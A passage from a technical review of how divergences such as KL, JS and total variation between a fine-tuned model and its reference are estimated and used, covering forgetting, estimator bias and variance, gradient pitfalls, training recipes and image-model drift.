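| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
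| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

RL had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. Without the RL models, the correlation between KL and forgetting falls to about 0.37. KL values from different tasks are hard to compare, since Llama lost nothing at 70.6 nats after RL on arithmetic, while Qwen lost 14 points at 3 nats after supervised training on general knowledge.

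*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether KL predicts forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that learned new facts from documents. After training on synthetic news, KL on the training data had correlations of 0.22 to 0.54 with losses in instruction following and maths. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation came from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none did. The results are too imprecise to confirm or refute the relationship.

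Model size may also affect forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, safety and helpfulness scores fell as per-token KL grew during fine-tuning on school maths, but larger models lost less. A curve relating KL to forgetting in small models might therefore overstate how much large ones forget.

### Which prompts to measure on

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because a language model's old tasks are too numerous to list. But a low KL on the new task doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities. A policy that matched its reference model on every maths prompt but produced nonsense on all others would have zero KL on maths.

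Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit that uses old-task prompts:

change in old-task reward ≤ B √(H × KL per token / 2),

where B is the range of the reward and H is the maximum response length. The KL here runs from the old policy to the new one, averaged over text that the old policy writes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, keeping the loss below 10 percentage points requires a KL of at most 0.0001 nats per token. The similar limit from Khan and colleagues also measures KL on the evaluation prompts. Both are upper limits, so a large old-task KL doesn't have to cause forgetting.

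Luo and colleagues trained models that read images and text on five tasks in sequence. With GRPO and no KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% on each task just after learning it, but 48.5% on the same tasks at the end. Adding a KL penalty on prompts from the current task changed these figures to 58.7% and 52.2%, but across three model sizes the penalty did not consistently improve final accuracy. This doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues tested KL on the new task as a penalty, not as a predictor of forgetting.

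The paper's method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It reached a final average of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best other RL method, and it also had lower KL on the old tasks. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. A weight penalty can therefore work well if it protects the right weights, even though the total distance moved by all weights predicts forgetting poorly.

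Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, use JS to compare movement on the new task with movement on old tasks. They trained five Qwen models on maths by supervised training, RL and on-policy distillation, in which a frozen teacher model scores each token the student writes. They then measured the average JS of next-token predictions on maths texts and on texts from seven other tasks. Forgetting was more consistently related to JS on the other tasks than to JS on maths.

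With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, RL moved predictions by 0.041 nats on maths and 0.003 on the other tasks, and accuracy on the other tasks rose by 0.2 percentage points. Distillation from a larger model moved predictions by only 0.006 nats on maths but 0.010 on the other tasks, and accuracy there fell by 2.7 points. Xu and colleagues calculated correlations over checkpoints from throughout training. The figures they published for the finished models give the following correlations with forgetting:

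| Starting model | Finished models | JS on maths | JS on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | −0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

JS measured on the other tasks has an advantage because Xu and colleagues also used those tasks to measure forgetting. They didn't calculate KL for the same models, so their results can't show whether JS predicts forgetting better than KL does. Still, changing the prompts raised the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.92. In the small-network comparison, replacing TV with forward KL raised R² from 0.80 to 0.96, equivalent to raising the correlation from 0.89 to 0.98. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the choice of prompts may matter as much as the choice of formula.

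One small study doesn't fit this pattern. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that their RL model had moved further than their supervised model, measured by forward KL on old tasks, yet forgot less. They suggest looking at circuits, the groups of attention heads that produce a behaviour. The RL model kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the supervised model kept 52%. But they studied one starting model, and began RL from the supervised model instead of the original. Comparing two trained models also can't show how well circuit overlap predicts forgetting in general.

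### What the correlations can establish

A measure that correlates strongly with forgetting is useful for predicting it, at least for similar models and tasks, but the correlation doesn't show that moving away from the reference model causes forgetting. Longer training and higher learning rates can increase both the distance moved and the amount forgotten, so almost anything that grows during training will correlate with forgetting to some extent. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 separate runs would.

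Experiments that restrict how far the policy moves are more informative about causes, and their results are mixed. The oracle labels reduced forgetting in the small network. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, the effect of a KL penalty varied between models trained on the same news articles. Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.2% on maths before training, 23.9% after training without the penalty and 36.2% after training with it. Llama 8B's instruction-following score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it.

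Some later papers treat the relationship as more settled than this evidence allows. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes a "KL-forgetting law" in its theory. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits Shenfeld and colleagues with a bound on forgetting based on KL on old prompts, but what they reported is a fitted curve relating forgetting to KL on new prompts.

Staying close to the original model also can't protect abilities that the original never had. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied problems that a model learned to solve during RL and later failed again. On maths, a KL penalty towards the original model limited new learning, and the model still lost more of these problems than when it was retrained on its own earlier successes.

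## How the numbers are estimated and used in practice

Most of the KL figures in the language-model experiments above are estimates, because the exact value is a sum over every possible response, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token responses. Software instead samples responses from the policy, computes each one's probability under both models, and averages some function of the two probabilities. The choice of function, unit, prompts and sampling settings can change the result a great deal, even for the same pair of models.

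### Three estimators of KL

Let r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the density ratio. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three functions of r that can be averaged over the policy's samples to estimate the KL. It tests them on two pairs of normal distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1. The means are 0.1 apart in the first pair (true KL 0.005) and 1 apart in the second (true KL 0.5). In the table, spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

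| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 | Spread at 0.005 | Bias at 0.5 | Spread at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is simply the log density ratio. Its average is correct, but individual samples are often negative, and when the models are close, the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Estimating the KL of 0.005 to within 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3.

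k2 is never negative. Its average is a different f-divergence, which agrees with KL only for small moves. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This addition averages zero over the policy's samples, so it leaves the mean unchanged while offsetting much of k1's fluctuation. k3 is never negative either, because log r is at most r − 1.

Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, but k3's advantage over k1 can disappear when the models are further apart. In the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 90%, the standard deviation of a single sample is 0.67 for k3 and 0.66 for k1. k2 can be biased in either direction, and in this example it averages 0.285, well below the true KL divergence of 0.368.

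Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found that k3 estimates varied much more than k1 estimates on whole responses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original model on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

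The problem comes from rare negative reviews, which have a very large r because the original model wrote them far more often than the tuned one does. Since k3 is k1 plus r − 1, the gap between the two estimates implies that r averaged about 0.52 in these samples, when its true mean is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, but missing a few of those rare reviews would also make the estimate too low.

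One estimator uses the whole vocabulary. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up these values. By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum is the KL over whole responses. In the film-review test, this estimator reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

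The new estimator, which sums next-token KLs, can have a larger spread than k1, although Amini and colleagues say it never can. For example, if a policy keeps only the reference model's responses that pass a test, every response it gives has the same density ratio. A single k1 sample then equals the exact KL, but the sum of next-token KLs can still vary between responses.

The new estimator also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with it and 18 with the standard one. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

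### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Changing the weights affects KL in two ways, as the problems with forward KL in PPO showed. It changes each response's log-ratio and how often the policy gives that response. The gradient of KL combines both effects, but when software differentiates an estimate on text the policy has already written, it captures only the first. Tang and Munos (2025) show how this affects each estimator in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

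For k1, the first effect averages zero, because probabilities sum to one and any gain for some responses is a loss for others. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise to training without pulling the policy back. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient for reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of its value. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref || π), the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call that direction "reverse".)

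Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts for how a policy update changes which responses are sampled, but not for how it changes the estimate for a given response. The sampling effect is the whole gradient for k1 but not for k3. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss have the same average gradient when the samples come from the current policy and the whole response counts as one action.

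The table shows how strongly each version pushes down the probability of a sampled response, where z is the response's density ratio. A negative value means the version pushes the probability up. The last column gives experimental results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which did not test k2.

| Version | Push | Ten times likelier | Ten times rarer | Training |
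|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | log z | 2.3 | −2.3 | Stable |
| k1 as loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unstable |
| k2 as loss | log z | 2.3 | −2.3 | – |
| k3 in reward | 1/z − 1 + log z | 1.4 | 6.7 | Collapsed |
| k3 as loss | 1 − 1/z | 0.9 | −9 | Stable |

k3 in the reward pushes a response that has become rare further down, just as forward KL does when PPO subtracts it from the reward. k3 as a loss pushes in the right direction but with the strength of a forward-KL penalty. This is the version in GRPO, whose developers chose it because k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL, according to Liu and colleagues. Some published "reverse KL" penalties are therefore closer to forward KL.

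Applying the loss token by token introduces another error. An early word can lead to text on which the two models differ greatly, but a token-level loss ignores that word's effect on the later KL. Tang and Munos point out that even the k2 version gives only part of the whole-response gradient. The k3 version sums forward KLs between next-token distributions, but on text written by the policy, so its gradient isn't that of the whole-response forward KL either.

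Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths with four KL penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. Putting the k3 estimate in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every strength. Using the k1 estimate as a loss made training unstable at some strengths for Qwen and at all but one for Llama.

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better final scores than k3 as a loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. However, these comparisons use equal coefficients, and forward and reverse KL differ in strength at the same coefficient. Weaker penalties also gave higher scores in these runs, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker penalty rather than a correct gradient.

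### What the other measures need

The other measures can also be estimated from samples, given each response's probability under both models. In the table, a is 1/(1 + r), the probability that the policy wrote the response if a fair coin toss chose which of the two models would write it.

| Measure | Samples from | Average of | Range of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | Policy | 1 − r, or 0 if r is above 1 | 0 to 1 |
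| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | Half from each model | log 2 + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) | 0 to log 2 |
| Forward KL | Reference model | log r | No limits |
| Chi-squared | Policy | 1/r − 1 | −1 to ∞ |

TV and JS are easy to estimate because no single response can dominate the average. With 2,500 independent samples, the standard error of either is at most 0.01. This precision is of little use for comparing heavily trained policies, because their TV and JS on whole responses are all close to the maximum.

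Schulman also shows how to estimate any f-divergence from the policy's samples alone. For forward KL, the estimate is the average of r log r − (r − 1). This avoids sampling from the reference model, but the average depends on rare responses with a very large r, which also make k3 unreliable.

Chi-squared averages the density ratio itself, so a few responses with huge ratios can account for nearly all of the average. If the log density ratio is normally distributed over the policy's responses, then at a KL of 5 nats, estimating KL to within 10% takes about 40 samples with k1, while estimating chi-squared equally well takes about 2.2 million. At 10 nats, KL takes about 20 samples and chi-squared about 49 billion. A smaller sample will usually miss the largest ratios and give a chi-squared estimate that is far too low.

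k3 has the same weakness with the two models exchanged. The variance of r over the policy's samples is exactly the chi-squared divergence of the reference model from the policy, which can be infinite.

Software can calculate all of these measures exactly for a single token by summing over the vocabulary, but this requires the full next-token distributions of both models. Training software often stores only the probability of the sampled token, because the full distributions take up far more memory.

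### Units, prompts and temperature

Even an accurate estimate is hard to interpret if it isn't labeled as per token or per response. Sun and colleagues' win rates peaked at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, which would total 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer but 200 to 480 nats for a 4,000-token chain of reasoning.

A per-token average can mean two things. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 990, and each has a total log-ratio of 5 nats. Dividing the combined 10 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.01 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token figures gives about 0.25.

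The same difference can look much larger when it is summed over a response than when it is reported per token. For *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length. By the end of training, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses differed by about 14 nats per token, which would add up to 1,400 nats over 100 tokens.

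The difference also depended on numerical precision. The 14 nats came from a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, as in training. With uncompressed 16-bit weights, the difference was about 6 nats per token. These figures are differences between log-ratios rather than KLs, but compressing one of the models could also distort KL estimates, which use the same log-probabilities.

Prompts affect both the size of a divergence, as Xu and colleagues showed, and the reliability of its estimate. In the film-review experiment, k3 was far less stable on neutral and negative prompts than on positive ones. Researchers who publish a divergence should therefore state which prompts it covers.

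Sampling temperature changes the distributions being compared. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, reverse KL is 0.368 with both models at a temperature of 1, 0.627 with both at 0.5, and 0.131 with both at 2.

The samples must also come from the distribution used to compute the policy's log-probabilities. If the policy in this example generates answers at a temperature of 0.5 but the software computes their log-probabilities at 1, k1 averages 0.561, which is not the KL at either temperature. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on text from any other source is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction. Discarding unlikely tokens or reusing text from an older version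 of the policy causes the same mismatch.

### Where in a response the policy has moved

An average over tokens doesn't show whether many tokens changed slightly or a few changed a lot. *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026) examined this for RL with checkable rewards by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions. One used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and the other used DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and allows larger updates. The team had each RL model answer competition maths problems, then calculated the JS divergence between its next-token distribution and the base model's at every position.

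Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence was near zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The larger changes were most common at the beginning of a response and, to a lesser extent, at the end. A version of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning had changed at many more positions.

Part of this sparsity could come from the measurement. The team calculated JS after removing unlikely tokens, as the sampling software does. If both models are nearly certain of the same token, this can remove every alternative and make JS exactly zero. But the changes were still sparse with different cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

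The team then tested whether the few large changes mattered. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the RL model chose the next token wherever JS exceeded a threshold. The other test reversed the roles. The table shows results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), along with the average number of swaps per response that changed the token.

| RL model | Main writer | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
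|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | RL model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to reproduce or erase the gain from RL. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. Most of the RL model's choices were already plausible under the base model. At positions with high JS divergence, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

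This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team swapped the tokens. It supports using JS to find important changes but doesn't show that JS works better than KL or TV, since the swaps used only JS. The method also needs the RL model at every position to decide where to swap, so the base model could not have made these improvements alone.

### Which training recipes still penalise KL

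Most RLHF implementations still penalise KL from a reference model as of 2026, according to Lambert's *Regularization*. Practice is more divided for reasoning models and agents. The table combines descriptions by Liu and colleagues with those from Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

| Recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Described by |
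|---|---|---|
| PPO for RLHF | k1 in the reward | Liu and colleagues |
| GRPO, used for DeepSeek-R1 | k3 as a loss | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPO | None | Liu and colleagues |
| ProRL | k2 as a loss, with periodic resets of the reference | Liu and colleagues |
| Open Instruct (default) | Fixed coefficient of 0.05, in the loss | Lambert |
| GLM-5 | None | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model | Lambert |
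| TMax | None | Lambert |

The main reason for dropping the penalty is that it slows learning. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert adds that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary. Lambert and colleagues left it out of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

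When the reference is reset, the penalty still limits how quickly the policy moves, but the policy can keep moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues report that resets in ProRL overcame the loss of performance that leads other developers to drop the penalty. After a reset, the logged KL restarts from zero and excludes all earlier movement.

The penalty may also help when training is asynchronous, with the policy learning from responses generated by a version several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that using k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss stabilised such runs where training without a penalty was unstable. They note that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

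Developers training agents have become more concerned about the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that generates its training data. The copy is out of date and may also run on different software that gives slightly different probabilities. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't address this gap. In the TMax experiments, instability grew once the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below five.

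Lambert describes a method called DPPO that excludes tokens from an update when the total variation (TV) is too large. It treats each token as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, so the TV is the difference between the sampled token's probabilities in the two copies of the model. If those probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, the density ratio is 10 but the TV is only 0.0009. Standard PPO limits the ratio instead, so it reacts strongly to very rare tokens.

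Some developers still log KL from the reference model after dropping the penalty. Lambert shows a public training log for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, which was trained with a KL coefficient of zero. Over about a million training responses, the KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased. Lambert says practitioners watch this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

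Logging KL requires running the reference model on each sampled response, which takes time and memory. A recipe with no reference model, such as Kimi's, avoids this overhead but doesn't log KL during training. Anyone with the original model and saved checkpoints can still calculate it afterwards on a sample of prompts.

### When the probability itself is out of reach: image models

All the estimators above need the probability of each output, which diffusion and flow models don't readily provide. These models turn random noise into an image over many small steps, so calculating the probability of a finished image would mean accounting for every path that could have produced it.

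Developers usually penalise the squared difference between the two models' steps instead. With suitable weights, this gives an upper bound on the KL between their finished images. But *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also penalises changes in the steps that leave the finished images the same.

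To measure drift in the images themselves, they generated 64 images per prompt with each model and passed them through Inception-v3 or DINOv2, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They then calculated the Fréchet distance between the two sets of features, which compares their means and covariances. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

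Passaro and colleagues also added a reward for images that differ from the trained model's other images and resemble the original model's. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to arrange objects as a prompt specifies, both with the step penalty alone and with the extra reward. At the same task score of 0.96, the extra reward reduced the Fréchet distance in Inception features from 119.9 to 110.8 and raised a separate measure of variety from 0.174 to 0.196.

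Passaro and colleagues compared the methods at equal task scores, which avoids the problem of comparing penalties with different strengths. However, the Fréchet distance misses any change that the chosen network's features don't capture, and it can be zero for different distributions that share a mean and covariance. With only 64 images per prompt, even two batches from the same model would have a distance above zero, so these figures are comparable only with others based on the same number of images and the same feature network.
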